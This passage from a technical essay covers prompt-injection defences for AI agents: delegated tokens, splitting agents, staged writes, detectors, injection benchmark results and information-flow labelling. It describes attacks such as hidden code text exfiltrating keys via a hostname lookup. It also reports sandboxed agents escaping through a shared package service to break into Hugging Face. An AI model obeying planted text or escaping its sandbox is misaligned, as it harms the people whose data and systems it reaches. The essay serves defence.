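3. The identity service issues a second token. It still names Ben, expires after a short time, and has a scope, which is a list of what the agent may do with it.
4. The payroll system looks up Ben's permissions and refuses.

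The agent can do only what both Ben's permissions and the token's scope allow:

permissions of the call = permissions of the user ∩ scope of the token

The exchange in step 2 is there because, if the agent forwarded Ben's first token, any service that received it could use it elsewhere in his name.

Delegated tokens stop Ben from using a builder's rights through chat. They don't protect against a ticket he leaves for Ava's agent to read, because the token then names Ava. The 2020 OAuth standard for exchanging tokens defines one field for the user and another for the program acting for that user, and it can also list programs that acted earlier in a chain. It has no field for someone like Ben, who only wrote text that the agent read.

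Costello's ServiceNow experiment had the same gap, because the agents already ran with their user's permissions. If the agents' permissions had covered only tickets, no ticket could have led them to make somebody an administrator. The leak would still have worked, because it required only reading one ticket and writing to another. Preventing it would have required limiting the agents to the one ticket the administrator wanted sorted.

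Agents with no signed-in user need accounts of their own, with as few permissions as the job allows.

### Removing tools and splitting agents

The surest way to stop an assistant from making a payment is to take away its payment tool. In Ava's company, this removes four of the 16 paths from a source to an action, including three of the nine that amplify privilege. These counts leave out customers, as before.

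| Change to the assistant | Paths | Amplifying paths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 9 |
| Remove the payment tool | 12 | 6 |
| Remove the payment and payroll tools | 8 | 3 |
| Remove only the finance folder | 12 | 8 |
| Replace it with three separate agents | 5 | 0 |

Taking away the finance folder, the most sensitive source, would keep its contents from leaking, but it would close only one amplifying path and barely reduce Ben's influence over payments. An administrator who starts with the most secret files will therefore miss most of the problem.

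In the last row of the table, the company divides reading and acting among separate agents according to who can write to each source. One agent reads tickets and the wiki and can only reply to tickets. Another reads code-review comments and merges code. A third reads the finance folder, approves payments and sends payroll data. Everyone who can write to an agent's sources is then authorized to perform that agent's actions themselves. The split fails if the agents can call each other.

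Blocking the finance agent from reading tickets also keeps out useful information. If Ben's ticket warns that a supplier has sent the same invoice twice, the finance agent won't see the warning and may pay both. The company could let the support agent pass on a fixed kind of answer, such as "possible duplicate: yes or no". Ben could still cause a wrong "yes" and delay a payment, but he couldn't use that answer to name a new payee.

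Willison proposed a more general version, the Dual LLM pattern, in 2023. One model sees the user's request and chooses the tools. A second model reads the untrusted text, has no tools, and returns results that the first model can pass along without reading. Under this design, Ben's note can't change the plan, but it can still supply a bad value, such as the wrong bank account for an invoice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also points out that separating instructions from data leaves tool arguments open to manipulation.

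Choosing which tools an agent needs is harder than choosing permissions for ordinary software. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions in advance. An agent's job changes with each request, so a fixed list will be too generous for some requests and too strict for others. The company could have a model choose permissions for each task, but that model could set the wrong limits.

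Even a short list of allowed tools can leave a way to leak data, so the tools' arguments need limits too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code, which asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running a common network test. Hidden text in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and put them into the name of the computer to be tested. Looking up that name sent the keys to the attacker's server.

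### Holding an agent's writes for checking

Some agents have to write something, or they would be no use. GitHub designed Agentic Workflows on the assumption that the agent will try to misuse whatever it can reach. The agent therefore proposes changes, and other software decides whether to make them. GitHub's *Security Architecture* sets out the stages:

1. Before the agent starts, software checks the role of whoever triggered the workflow and cleans the incoming text. It turns web-page tags into plain text, for example, and removes links to sites that aren't on an approved list.
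2. The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment on a temporary machine, with read-only access to GitHub. A firewall lets it contact only the domains that the team has listed.
3. When the agent tries to post a comment or open a pull request, the software saves the proposal without carrying it out.
4. After the agent stops, fixed rules check what kinds of change it proposed, how many, and what they contain. A team might allow at most three pull requests per run. The rules can also strip out web addresses and access tokens.
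5. A separate job gives the proposals to a language model with instructions to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. If it finds any, the workflow ends and GitHub makes no changes.
6. Other jobs carry out the approved proposals, each with narrow permissions. The job that posts comments, for instance, can't change code.

Separate containers hold the credentials for the language model and outside tools, and they forward the agent's requests. The agent's own container has no copy of the credentials, so an injected instruction to find and publish them should fail even if the agent tries to follow it. However, code running inside the agent's container may still be able to use the forwarding service without reading the credentials.

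The stages limit the damage well when an agent tries to do something unusual, such as opening fifty pull requests. They are weaker against a harmful action that looks ordinary, such as the single comment in GitLost. The firewall didn't stop that comment because GitHub itself published the text. Rules that search for access tokens are also unlikely to catch a couple of lines of ordinary prose from a private file.

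GitHub acknowledges that staging doesn't protect against tokens created with the wrong permissions. GitLost's broad token was one example, and Cline's weak point was a shared cache. A team that adopts this design therefore still has to check what its tokens can read and what its jobs share.

A firewall can fail if a permitted service can make requests on the agent's behalf. In 2026, OpenAI ran agents in separate sandboxes with restricted internet access and some of the models' safeguards turned off. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the agents communicated with each other and reached the wider internet through a shared service for downloading software packages. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without an outside attacker directing them. EchoLeak also got data out through a trusted Microsoft service. GitHub's firewall lets teams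 approve the usual package sites as a group, so an auditor should find out what each approved site can forward or store.

The model that checks the proposals in step 5 has no write access, which limits the harm if it makes a mistake. But by default GitHub uses the same AI engine for the checker as for the agent, and the checker reads output that an attacker may have influenced, so it could make the same mistake as the agent. Persuasive wording has no effect on the fixed rules in step 4, so a company should do as much of the checking there as it can.

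Ava's company could have the assistant place each proposed payment in a queue, where ordinary code would reject it if the bank account differed from the one on file or the amount exceeded a limit. This would stop Ben from substituting his own account, but his ticket could still prompt an early payment to a genuine supplier, because the queue contains the payee and the amount but not whose text led to the proposal.

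### Detectors and trained resistance

A detector is a classifier that flags anything in incoming text that resembles a planted instruction. Other defences change how the model handles incoming text. Spotlighting marks untrusted passages so that the model can distinguish them from the user's request. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate fields and trains the model to follow only the instructions. SecAlign trains the model to prefer responses that ignore a planted instruction over responses that obey it.

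Anthropic combines training with detectors. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, says that many of its products check the results of tool calls for planted instructions before the model acts on them. Claude Code also has a classifier that can block dangerous actions the model tries to take. Having to get past the model and the detectors should make attacks harder, but it doesn't rule them out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which attacks developed separately against a model and its guard defeated the two together.

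The same card reports results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The attacks come from public competitions, like those Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe, in which people planted text to try to make agents do harmful things. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models and ran them in 37 scenarios. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within the stated number of attempts.

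| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company | not given | not given | 9.2% |

Most of the other companies' models had attack success rates between 24% and 53% at 15 attempts. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protection against injection, but with Anthropic's general safety classifiers on. In 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, those classifiers handed the task to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. These handoffs don't explain the low rate, because attacks succeeded about equally rarely with either model.

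The attack success rate depends heavily on how the agent works. At 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code, and 0.0% when it called tools. In February, VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.6. None of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding task. When the agent controlled a screen, the success rate was 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, which extra safeguards reduced to 57.1%. Companies should therefore connect an agent to their payment system through a tool instead of a screen where they can.

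These numbers are much better than those from a year ago. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported an attack success rate of 33.6% at ten attempts on an earlier Gray Swan test. Because the tests differ, the drop from 33.6% to 0.7% is not an exact measure of progress. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Opus 5's rate at 15 attempts as 2.0%, while the September card gives 4.8%. The difference is probably due mostly to the nine scenarios and 670 attacks that Anthropic added to its report in between.

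The Decoder also reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. This result probably depended on the added safeguards, because Anthropic writes in the later card that its browser attacks still work on recent models without them. Anthropic also warns in that card that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give false confidence. A real attacker can change the wording after each failure, and a public form may allow unlimited tries.

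Newer models remain vulnerable to injection. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but also finds the model more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* used long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Although PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, its finding is consistent with success rates that are low but not zero.

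Buyers may struggle to get comparable figures for other models. In a comparison of safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic showed how its rates rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, based on known attacks, and Google published no injection results. Buyers should ask each supplier how many attempts its tests allowed, what kind of agent was tested and which safeguards were in use.

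All these tests count harmful actions, such as stealing data or moving money, but not a summary that puts Ben's supplier at the top. Detection also helps only if something acts on the result. In ShareLeak, the data got out despite a warning.

### The same sentence from two authors

Better training could reduce these rates further, but Buckley and Schroeder de Witt argued in November 2026 that it couldn't guarantee that an agent respects people's permissions, because the text alone doesn't contain the information needed.

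Suppose Ava asks the assistant to deal with the notes in a shared folder, and one note reads, "Pay this supplier's overdue invoice today." Suppose also that the model receives exactly the same text whether Ava or Ben wrote the note. Call this text x, and let D(x) be the decision of a defence that uses only x and always gives the same answer to the same input. Since x is the same in both cases, D(x) must be too.

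| Decision | If Ava wrote the note | If Ben wrote the note |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the payment | Correct | Ben causes a payment he may not make |
| Refuse the payment | Ava's proper instruction fails | Correct |

Either decision is wrong in one of the cases. Randomizing the decision doesn't help, because a defence that allows Ava's payment with probability p also allows Ben's with probability p. To distinguish the cases, the defence needs information from outside the text about who wrote the note.

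Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's argument establishes that a defence of this kind can't block every unauthorised action and also allow every authorised one, which is the result that matters to a company that wants its assistant to do some work. Their formal statement of the result is a little too strong. They write that no such defence can guarantee that it never admits an unauthorised action, but one that refuses everything can, as they recognise elsewhere in the paper.

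The argument also assumes the worst case, in which the model may propose any action after reading any text. Real models are much better than that, and Fable 5.1 ignored nearly all the attacks in Gray Swan's test, so the argument doesn't predict how often Ben would succeed. It does show that more training of the same kind can't turn a low attack success rate in testing into a guarantee.

The software could tell the model who wrote each note. If it adds "written by Ben" above the text, the two inputs are no longer identical, and a good model could refuse the payment in Ben's case. This is worth doing and would probably prevent many mistakes. But Ben could type "written by Ava" inside his note, and work by Ye and colleagues suggests that models may rely more on a passage's style than on the tag around it. Once the software has a reliable record of the author, it can check that person's permissions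 itself instead of leaving the check to the model.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also argue that permissions can't replace the model's judgement. Suppose Ava wrote everything the assistant has read, and she is allowed both to approve payments and to send payroll data. A permission check would allow either action, so the model has to work out from her request which one she wanted.

Filters and training are therefore most useful on the paths that a company deliberately leaves open, such as the one from customers' tickets to the assistant's replies. A customer could write a ticket that tricks the assistant into promising an absurd refund. Permission checks will not catch this, because the assistant is allowed to read tickets and reply to them. A well-trained model may recognise the trick, and a fixed rule can block replies that promise money.

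## Tracking whose text influenced an action and the rules that use the record

Software can check Ben's permissions before Ava's assistant approves a payment, but only if it has a record that Ben's text influenced the payment. Usually, the software labels each piece of data with who wrote it, how far to trust it, or who may read it. When the assistant produces something new from several pieces of data, the software works out the new label from the old ones. This is called taint tracking. Information-flow control adds rules that use the labels to allow or block actions.

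### How labels combine

Ordinary access control decides whether a program may open a file, but not where the contents may go afterwards. Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), filled this gap by assigning every piece of data to a security class and listing which classes it may flow into. Write A → B if data in class A may flow into class B, and A ⊕ B for the class of anything computed from both. A program may store a result computed from data in classes A₁ to Aₙ in a place of class B only if:

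A₁ ⊕ A₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ → B

Denning gives the example of a system with medical, financial and criminal records. A report that draws on a person's medical and financial records belongs to the class {medical, financial}, and it may flow only to places cleared for both. These classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a single least restrictive class that respects the restrictions on both. A mixture of information from two classes gets that class as its label. The lattice also lets software check each flow separately, because a sequence of permitted flows can never add up to a forbidden one.

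Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply the same mathematics to agents. Their confidentiality labels can list the people who may read a document. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Integrity labels can list everyone who may have written a document, and these lists combine the other way:

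{A, B, C} ∪ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}

As an assistant reads more, fewer people may read its output and more people may have influenced it.

A simpler integrity label is a trust level. When data mixes, *APPA* (2026) gives the result the lower of the two levels. K. J. Biba's low-water-mark rule of 1977 does the same to running programs, or processes. After a process reads a file:

new level of the process = min(old level of the process, level of the file)

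A process may change only files at or below its own trust level, and reading lower-trust data lowers the process to that data's level. It can then no longer change higher-trust files. The data can't reach a file above its original level indirectly either, however many processes pass it along. The drawback is that a process that reads the wrong file can lose the ability to change files it needs to change, and must restart to get its level back.

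### Three rules for using labels

Labels have no effect until a rule uses them. The first two rules below are from Costa and colleagues, and the third is from Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's Conflux.

- The trust rule: take an action with real consequences only if everything that influenced it is trusted.
- The reader rule: send data only to people who may read every source it came from.
- The permission rule: take an action only if everyone who influenced it may perform that action.

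Suppose Ava's company classes tickets as untrusted and its other sources as trusted. The rules then give different answers:

| What the assistant does | Trust rule | Reader rule | Permission rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads Ben's ticket for Ava, then approves a payment | blocks | allows | blocks |
| Reads Dana's code-review comment for Ava, then approves a payment | allows | allows | blocks |
| Reads Ben's ticket for Dana, then replies to it | blocks | allows | allows |
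| Reads Ava's payroll file for Ava, then sends it to Ben by mistake | allows | blocks | allows |

Like Meta's Rule of Two, the trust rule classifies each source as trusted or untrusted, whatever the action. It therefore lets Dana's comment lead to a payment and stops the assistant from answering a harmless ticket. The permission rule avoids both errors by checking each person's permissions for the specific action.

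Only the reader rule stops the payroll mistake. The permission rule checks that Ava may send payroll data, but not who receives it. The trust rule allows the email because nothing untrusted prompted it. Costa and colleagues argue that a disclosure under these conditions can be assumed to be intentional. That is reasonable if Ava chose the recipient, but less so if the model did, because, as they also note, models make mistakes even when all their data is trusted.

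A company can apply several rules at once. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt combine the permission rule with separate checks on who may read the data, who may see the action, and whether anyone needs to consent. Any of these checks can block an action, even if it passes the others.

### The permission rule in full

Let A(d) be the set of recorded authors of document d. The influencing principals of a run, C, are the authors of everything the model has received, including the user's request. Before an action, the software adds the recorded authors of any arguments that affect what the action does, such as the payee. It then allows only the actions that everyone in C may perform:

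Permitted(C) = the set of actions a such that P(u, a) for every u in C

This is the intersection of their permissions. In Ava's company it works out as follows:

| People in C | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| Ava | Reply to tickets, approve payments, send payroll data |
| Dana | Reply to tickets, merge code |
| Ava and Ben | Reply to tickets |
| Ava and Dana | Reply to tickets |

After Ava's assistant reads Ben's ticket, it may only reply to tickets. Adding a person to C can remove permissions but never add any. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe this as a version of Biba's rule that keeps people's names instead of a single level. The names matter in the last row of the table, where neither Ava nor Dana ranks above the other, and a run influenced by both may do only what each is allowed to do.

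The rule applies in the same way whether or not a text is an attack. In one of the paper's examples, Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with the status given in a report by Ben. Ben's report determines what the agent writes, and the rule permits the update as long as both Ava and Ben are allowed to make it. A company that classed Ben's reports as untrusted would have to block this update under the trust rule.

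No other rule based on the same list of people and the same permissions can safely allow more, because any extra action would be one that somebody in C isn't permitted to perform. A more precise record could allow more if it showed that some people in C had no influence on the action.

Applied strictly, the rule also blocks influence that a company wants, such as a ticket from Ben that triggers a small refund. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe a form of delegation for such cases. Ava could give Ben permission for a particular action, up to a limit and for a fixed time, but never for more than she is allowed to do herself. They haven't enabled delegation in their software, and their theorem doesn't cover it.

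### What the theorem assumes and how the proof works

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that their rule never lets an action run if someone who influenced it lacks permission for it, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. Every action goes through the check, and none runs unless the check allows it.
2. The record names everyone whose input influenced the action. This includes anyone who influenced the choice of tool or controlled which messages reached the model. A document's recorded authors include the authors of whatever it was made from.
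3. The software makes the same decision as the rule.
4. The action that runs is the one the software checked, and nobody's permissions change between the check and the action.
5. The record names at least one person, and no input has an unknown author.

The proof follows a run one event at a time. At the start, C contains everyone who wrote the initial input. When the assistant reads a document, the software adds that document's authors to C, including everyone who wrote its sources. When the model proposes an action, nobody gains any permissions.

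Suppose an action a runs, and let I be the set of people who actually influenced it. By the second assumption, I ⊆ C. By the first and third, P(u, a) holds for every u in C, so it holds for every u in I. By the fourth, this is true of the action that ran, at the time it ran. The action therefore doesn't escalate privilege. The fifth assumption is there because a check on an empty list would pass automatically, and a check on an unknown author would be meaningless.

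The proof assumes nothing about the model's behaviour, so the result holds even for a model that obeys every planted instruction. But the proof is short because the second assumption takes the hardest part for granted, which is knowing who influenced the action. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call this assumption the most contestable of the five. They don't prove that their own software satisfies the third, and their tests with live agents covered only reading, so they haven't yet shown the rule blocking a real agent's actions.

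### How an author's name disappears

Laundering happens when Ava copies Ben's text into her own document and the record names only her. It defeats the permission rule without anyone breaking into anything. Suppose the copied text says that a supplier needs paying today, and Ava later asks the assistant to deal with everything in the document. The software finds C = {Ava} and allows the payment. If the record had kept Ben's name, the software would have found C = {Ava, Ben} and refused.

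Software can prevent laundering more easily when the agent does the copying, because the software can log what the agent has read. Whenever the agent writes to a location, *Kairos* (2026) gives that location the combined labels of everything the agent read beforehand. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line shell for agents, stores labels with files so that the labels are still there in later sessions.

Tracking copied words isn't enough, because text can influence an action without any of its words appearing in that action. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a model choosing a tool because of an attacker's text, even though the tool's name comes from a trusted list. Similarly, a payment might contain only the supplier's details from the company's own files, yet the assistant may have made it because Ben complained that it was late.

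Denning called this kind of influence an implicit flow. The instruction "if a = 0 then b := 0" doesn't copy a into b, but anyone who knows that b wasn't 0 before can learn from b whether a is 0. *SPA* (2026) handles implicit flows in an agent's plan by labelling the plan's conditions as well as its data. If low-trust data decides whether a step runs, that step inherits the data's restrictions.

In Denning's example, an observer can learn something about a from b even when the instruction leaves b unchanged. Someone's text can likewise cause an assistant not to act. If Ben's ticket persuades the assistant not to pay an invoice, the permission rule has no action to check, so Ben may be able to prevent a payment even though he can't cause one.

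Copying by people is harder to track. An office program could keep Ben's name when Ava pastes his paragraph, but it can't detect when she retypes what she remembers. His name should also sometimes be removed. If Ava reads the ticket, investigates the supplier and writes her own recommendation, she has made the decision, but the rules would block it if the record still listed Ben. The company therefore needs endorsement, a way for an authorised person to take responsibility for low-trust content.

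### Why the order of reading matters

Suppose Ava asks the assistant to pay an approved invoice and to answer Ben's ticket. The outcome depends on which it does first:

| Order | Step | People in C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket first | Read the ticket | Ava, Ben | |
| | Approve the payment | Ava, Ben | refused |
| | Reply to the ticket | Ava, Ben | allowed |
| Payment first | Approve the payment | Ava | allowed |
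| | Read the ticket | Ava, Ben | |
| | Reply to the ticket | Ava, Ben | allowed |

If the assistant pays first, both tasks succeed and nobody gains any permissions. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call choosing the order "exposure planning". It works here because the payment doesn't depend on the ticket. If Ava had asked the assistant to pay the amount stated in the ticket, no order would have worked. Paying first also has the same drawback as splitting the agents, because the assistant pays without seeing any warning in Ben's ticket.

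The assistant must also start with a clean context. If it loads the whole inbox at the beginning of each session, or keeps a memory of last week's tickets, Ben is in C before Ava asks for anything. This lets people with little access obstruct the assistant. Once Ava's assistant has read a stranger's email, the permission rule could stop it from making any payments for the rest of the session.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses a label that sums up everything an agent has read so far. If a sub-agent with its own label does the reading, the main agent's label stays the same. This protection ends if the main agent reads the sub-agent's answer, because Ben's text may have influenced the answer.

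Branches are needed more often than Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest. In one of their examples, each of two people has written a document and may perform one action that the other may not. They write that an agent can read the first document and perform the first action, then read the second document and perform the second action. But the first document's author is still in C when the agent reaches the second action, and since that person may not perform it, their rule blocks it. The plan works only if the agent performs the second action in a separate branch that nothing from the first document's author has influenced.

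At Ava's company, a payment based on Ava's folder and a merge based on Dana's comments therefore need separate runs. Dana has to start the merge run, because a request from Ava would put Ava in C.

### Why labels creep

A language model generates each output from its whole context, and the code does not show which parts the model used. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that, for now, software has to assume that the output carries the labels of all the inputs. *Agent libOS* (2026) follows this policy and never drops a label merely because the model seems to have ignored the labeled input.

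This caution leads to label creep, in which labels grow more restrictive as data mixes, until they block most useful actions. After Ava's assistant has read some tickets, a wiki page and a few code reviews, C includes all three employees and the assistant may only reply to tickets. Any file it then saves carries the same label, and so does any later session that reads the file. *Flowsh* acknowledges that some of these labels come from inputs that had no influence.

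Better records of authorship can reduce the problem before anyone examines the model. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared three kinds of authorship record on 351 invented cases. An agent could complete the task safely in 208 of them, and 48 were open to abuse.

| Who the record names | Average number of people | Safe tasks blocked | Vulnerable cases let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person making the request | 1.00 | 0 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
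| Everyone who could have written the data | 8.62 | 35 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| The people who actually contributed | 3.08 | 0 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

No model took part, so these figures don't predict how often a real assistant would be blocked, but they do show an advantage of checking each action as it happens. An auditor's map has to list everyone who could write to a source, whereas the software can consider only those who did, if it has a reliable record of them. Switching to that record removed all the unnecessary blocking in these cases.

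### Whole contexts, single arguments and estimated influence

Even with perfect records of authorship, the software needs a rule for how far each label spreads inside the model. The simplest rule applies one label to the whole context, and that label covers every action the agent takes from then on. This rule misses no influence that passes through the model, but it causes the most label creep.

Per-argument labels mark each part of a tool call separately. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send three emails to a colleague on Slack. The model can choose the tool and the recipient from the user's request alone. The software stores the emails in a variable, which the model passes along without reading them, as in Willison's Dual LLM pattern. The tool choice and recipient are therefore trusted, and only the message body is untrusted. If the model had read the emails first,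 every part of the call would carry their label.

With this arrangement, Ava could name a supplier and an amount and have the assistant attach Ben's ticket as a note. Ben's text would influence the note but not who gets paid. If the assistant took the bank account number from the ticket, a check on that argument would block the payment.

Santos-Grueiro goes further and requires separate authority for each argument of a tool call and for the call itself. For example, an error log may supply the path of the file that failed, but it may not be used to choose the tool, mark a change as approved or trigger a second attempt.

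Somebody has to classify every argument of every tool, which is difficult partly because harmless-looking text can have effects. For example, a comment may contain a command that starts a bot, and a database query is both text and an action. Santos-Grueiro's design therefore rejects any unclassified argument. Quoted text also keeps its low-trust label, so it is still untrusted when another agent reads it.

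A third approach is to estimate which inputs the model used and drop the labels of the rest. Asking the assistant for its sources is an unreliable way to do this. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the evidence that supports a decision from whatever influenced it. A false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it, so an accurate list of supporting evidence could leave the note out.

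Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, examine three ways of measuring influence from the model's computation, and find a weakness in each:

- Removing an input to see whether the output changes fails when the context repeats the information. If Ben makes the same complaint in two tickets, removing either one may change nothing, so both look harmless. After the researchers added two extra copies of a passage, the chance that this test ranked the original above an unrelated passage fell from at least 93% to between 54% and 69%, where 50% is guessing.
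- Measuring how sensitive the output is to small changes in an input fails when the model is confident. The signal shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word it chose. At 99% confidence, very little of the signal is left, even if the input decided the answer.
- Measuring attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, gives false alarms because models read things they don't use. It can also miss real influence, since an input that gets very little attention may still decide the output.

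Sightline also uses attention, but it learns from annotated examples which patterns indicate real use. It sets its threshold so that, on average, it misses no more than a chosen share of real influences. In a test on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted injections, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels from a small open model's tool calls. With the remaining labels, a version of the trust rule still blocked all 34 tool calls that carried out attacks.

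This is a promising way to reduce label creep, but the company's guarantee becomes a limit on the average rate of misses, which holds only if the system's real inputs resemble the examples used to set the threshold. Someone trying to get past the check can write text that doesn't resemble those examples. The test used the benchmark's own attacks, so it doesn't show how Sightline would perform against an attack designed to fool it. If Sightline misses Ben's influence on a payment, the theorem's second assumption is false for that payment. A company could reasonably use estimates for low-stakes actions and keep whole-context or per-argument labels for payments.

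### What the rules do not cover

The Conflux theorem does not cover messages. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt treat a message as a disclosure, so it is subject to the checks on visibility and consent instead of the permission rule. Costa and colleagues likewise treat an agent's answer to its user as having no consequences of its own. Both designs can therefore let a slanted summary through, and a payment that Ava then approves by hand never goes through the check.

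The permission rule also doesn't detect authorised people working together. If the company had a second finance manager, that person and Ava could each plant text for the other's assistant to act on. Both are allowed to approve payments, so every check would pass. A company that wants two people to approve large payments independently needs a separate rule for that.

The rule also enforces whatever permissions the company has recorded, including mistakes. If Ben joins a group that may approve payments and nobody removes him when the job ends, his tickets can still cause payments. This doesn't violate the theorem, which guarantees only that the assistant follows the access-control lists.

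Finally, people can misuse authority they already have. Ben is allowed to reply to tickets, so a ticket from him could lead the assistant to send a customer a rude or false reply. Ava is allowed to approve payments, so a careless sentence from her could lead the assistant to pay the wrong amount.

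## Systems that track and enforce, and what they cost

GitHub, Microsoft and several research groups have built systems that implement parts of these rules. How well such a system would work at a company like Ava's depends largely on where its labels come from, because a system that labels every employee as trusted treats Ben's text the same as Ava's.

### Removing text before the model reads it

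GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub (2026) moved to public preview on 11 June, can filter what an agent reads. The filter goes by an author's standing in the project and by whether a maintainer has accepted the text. It has five levels:

| Level | What GitHub puts there |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the main branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Text from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
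| Unapproved | Text from past and first-time contributors |
| None | Text from people with no history in the project |
| Blocked | Text from accounts on the team's block list |

A team chooses a minimum level for each workflow. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains what happens next:

1. The agent asks a GitHub tool for something, such as the comments on an issue. A gateway between the agent and GitHub intercepts the reply.
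2. A component called a guard labels each comment. It knows GitHub's conventions, for example that a collaborator's comment counts as approved.
3. A reference monitor, a small program that makes the decision, compares each label with the team's minimum and drops the comments that fall short.
4. The agent receives whatever is left. The gateway logs each comment it dropped, along with the author's name.

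The monitor compares sets of tags without knowing what they mean. Let I be a set of integrity tags, and let S be a set of secrecy tags, which record the private repositories that data came from. The agent may read an item only if:

I(agent's minimum) ⊆ I(item) and S(item) ⊆ S(agent)

It may write to a destination only if:

I(destination) ⊆ I(agent) and S(agent) ⊆ S(destination)

If GitHub connects another service, such as a ticket tracker, it has to write a new guard but can keep the same monitor.

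This design avoids label creep on the integrity side, because low-trust text never enters the context and so never lowers the agent's label. But the agent also can't use that text. On public repositories the default minimum is approved, which would hide most strangers' bug reports from an agent that sorts them. The filter is therefore weakest for the tasks that involve the most text from outsiders. GitHub Next suggests a minimum of unapproved for sorting issues, and GitHub suggests none for detecting spam, as long as somebody reviews the output.

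Merging text also raises it to the highest trust level. If Dana merges Ben's correction to a help page, a workflow that accepts only merged content will treat the correction as fully trusted.

### Colleagues who share a private repository

In a private repository, the filter treats everything as "approved", and GitHub sets no minimum level by default. If Ava's company keeps its code private, Ben's comments get the same level as Dana's. Setting the minimum to "approved" would remove nothing, and setting it to "merged" would remove both Ben's and Dana's comments.

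The company could get closer to the permission rule with the block list, which overrides every other setting and also works in private repositories. For a workflow that merges code, the list would contain everyone who isn't allowed to merge. Each workflow would need its own list, because Ben is allowed to reply to tickets, and somebody would have to update the lists whenever permissions changed. GitHub also doesn't apply the block list to setup steps that run before the agent starts. And if Dana pasted Ben's words into her own comment, the filter would treat them as hers.

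Secrecy was the other gap. GitHub Next wrote that the system tracked secrecy but did not yet control it, so integrity filtering could not prevent a leak from one repository to another. This had at least partly changed by July 2026. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a code change merged on 12 July, lets a team switch off protections against private data reaching public places, or exempt particular servers from part of them. The product's strict mode does not allow the team to switch them off completely. The change came six days after Noma published GitLost, but GitHub doesn't mention a connection.

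These protections cover private data sent to public destinations, so they may not keep one private repository's contents out of another. The gateway can in principle block such transfers, because each output channel has a list of the secrecy tags it accepts. According to GitHub's documentation for the gateway, this list matches the repositories the team has named. But if the team has allowed all repositories, which is the default when it sets a minimum level without naming any, the channel accepts everything. An auditor should name the repositories and search the workflow files for the new opt-out.

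### Planning before reading

Other designs keep the low-trust text but hide it from the model that chooses the actions. Willison's Dual LLM pattern of 2023 is the simplest version, and *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, turned it into a system called CaMeL. Suppose Ava asks her assistant to send Ben the delivery date from the supplier's latest email. CaMeL would handle this as follows:

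1. A model that sees only Ava's request writes a short program: find the email, extract the date, send it to Ben.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs the date, a second model with no tools reads the email and returns it.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks this record against the company's rules before every tool call.

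As with Willison's pattern, the supplier can't add a step but can still give a false date. The design also works poorly for open-ended requests. If Ava asks the assistant to do whatever Ben's ticket needs, a model that hasn't read the ticket can't write the program.

On the AgentDojo benchmark in 2025, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in force, while an undefended agent completed 84%. *Flowsh* notes that AgentDojo's tasks are too simple to require a command line, so the seven-point gap is a poor estimate of how much CaMeL would reduce performance over a day of coding or office work.

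Prompt Flow Integrity, also from 2025, splits the agent into a trusted part and an untrusted part and gives each only the permissions it needs. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) point out that this protects the agent's sequence of steps but doesn't stop someone from asking for private data without changing that sequence. DualView, from 2026, applies the dual-model idea to files by showing the agent copies in which variables replace the untrusted passages.

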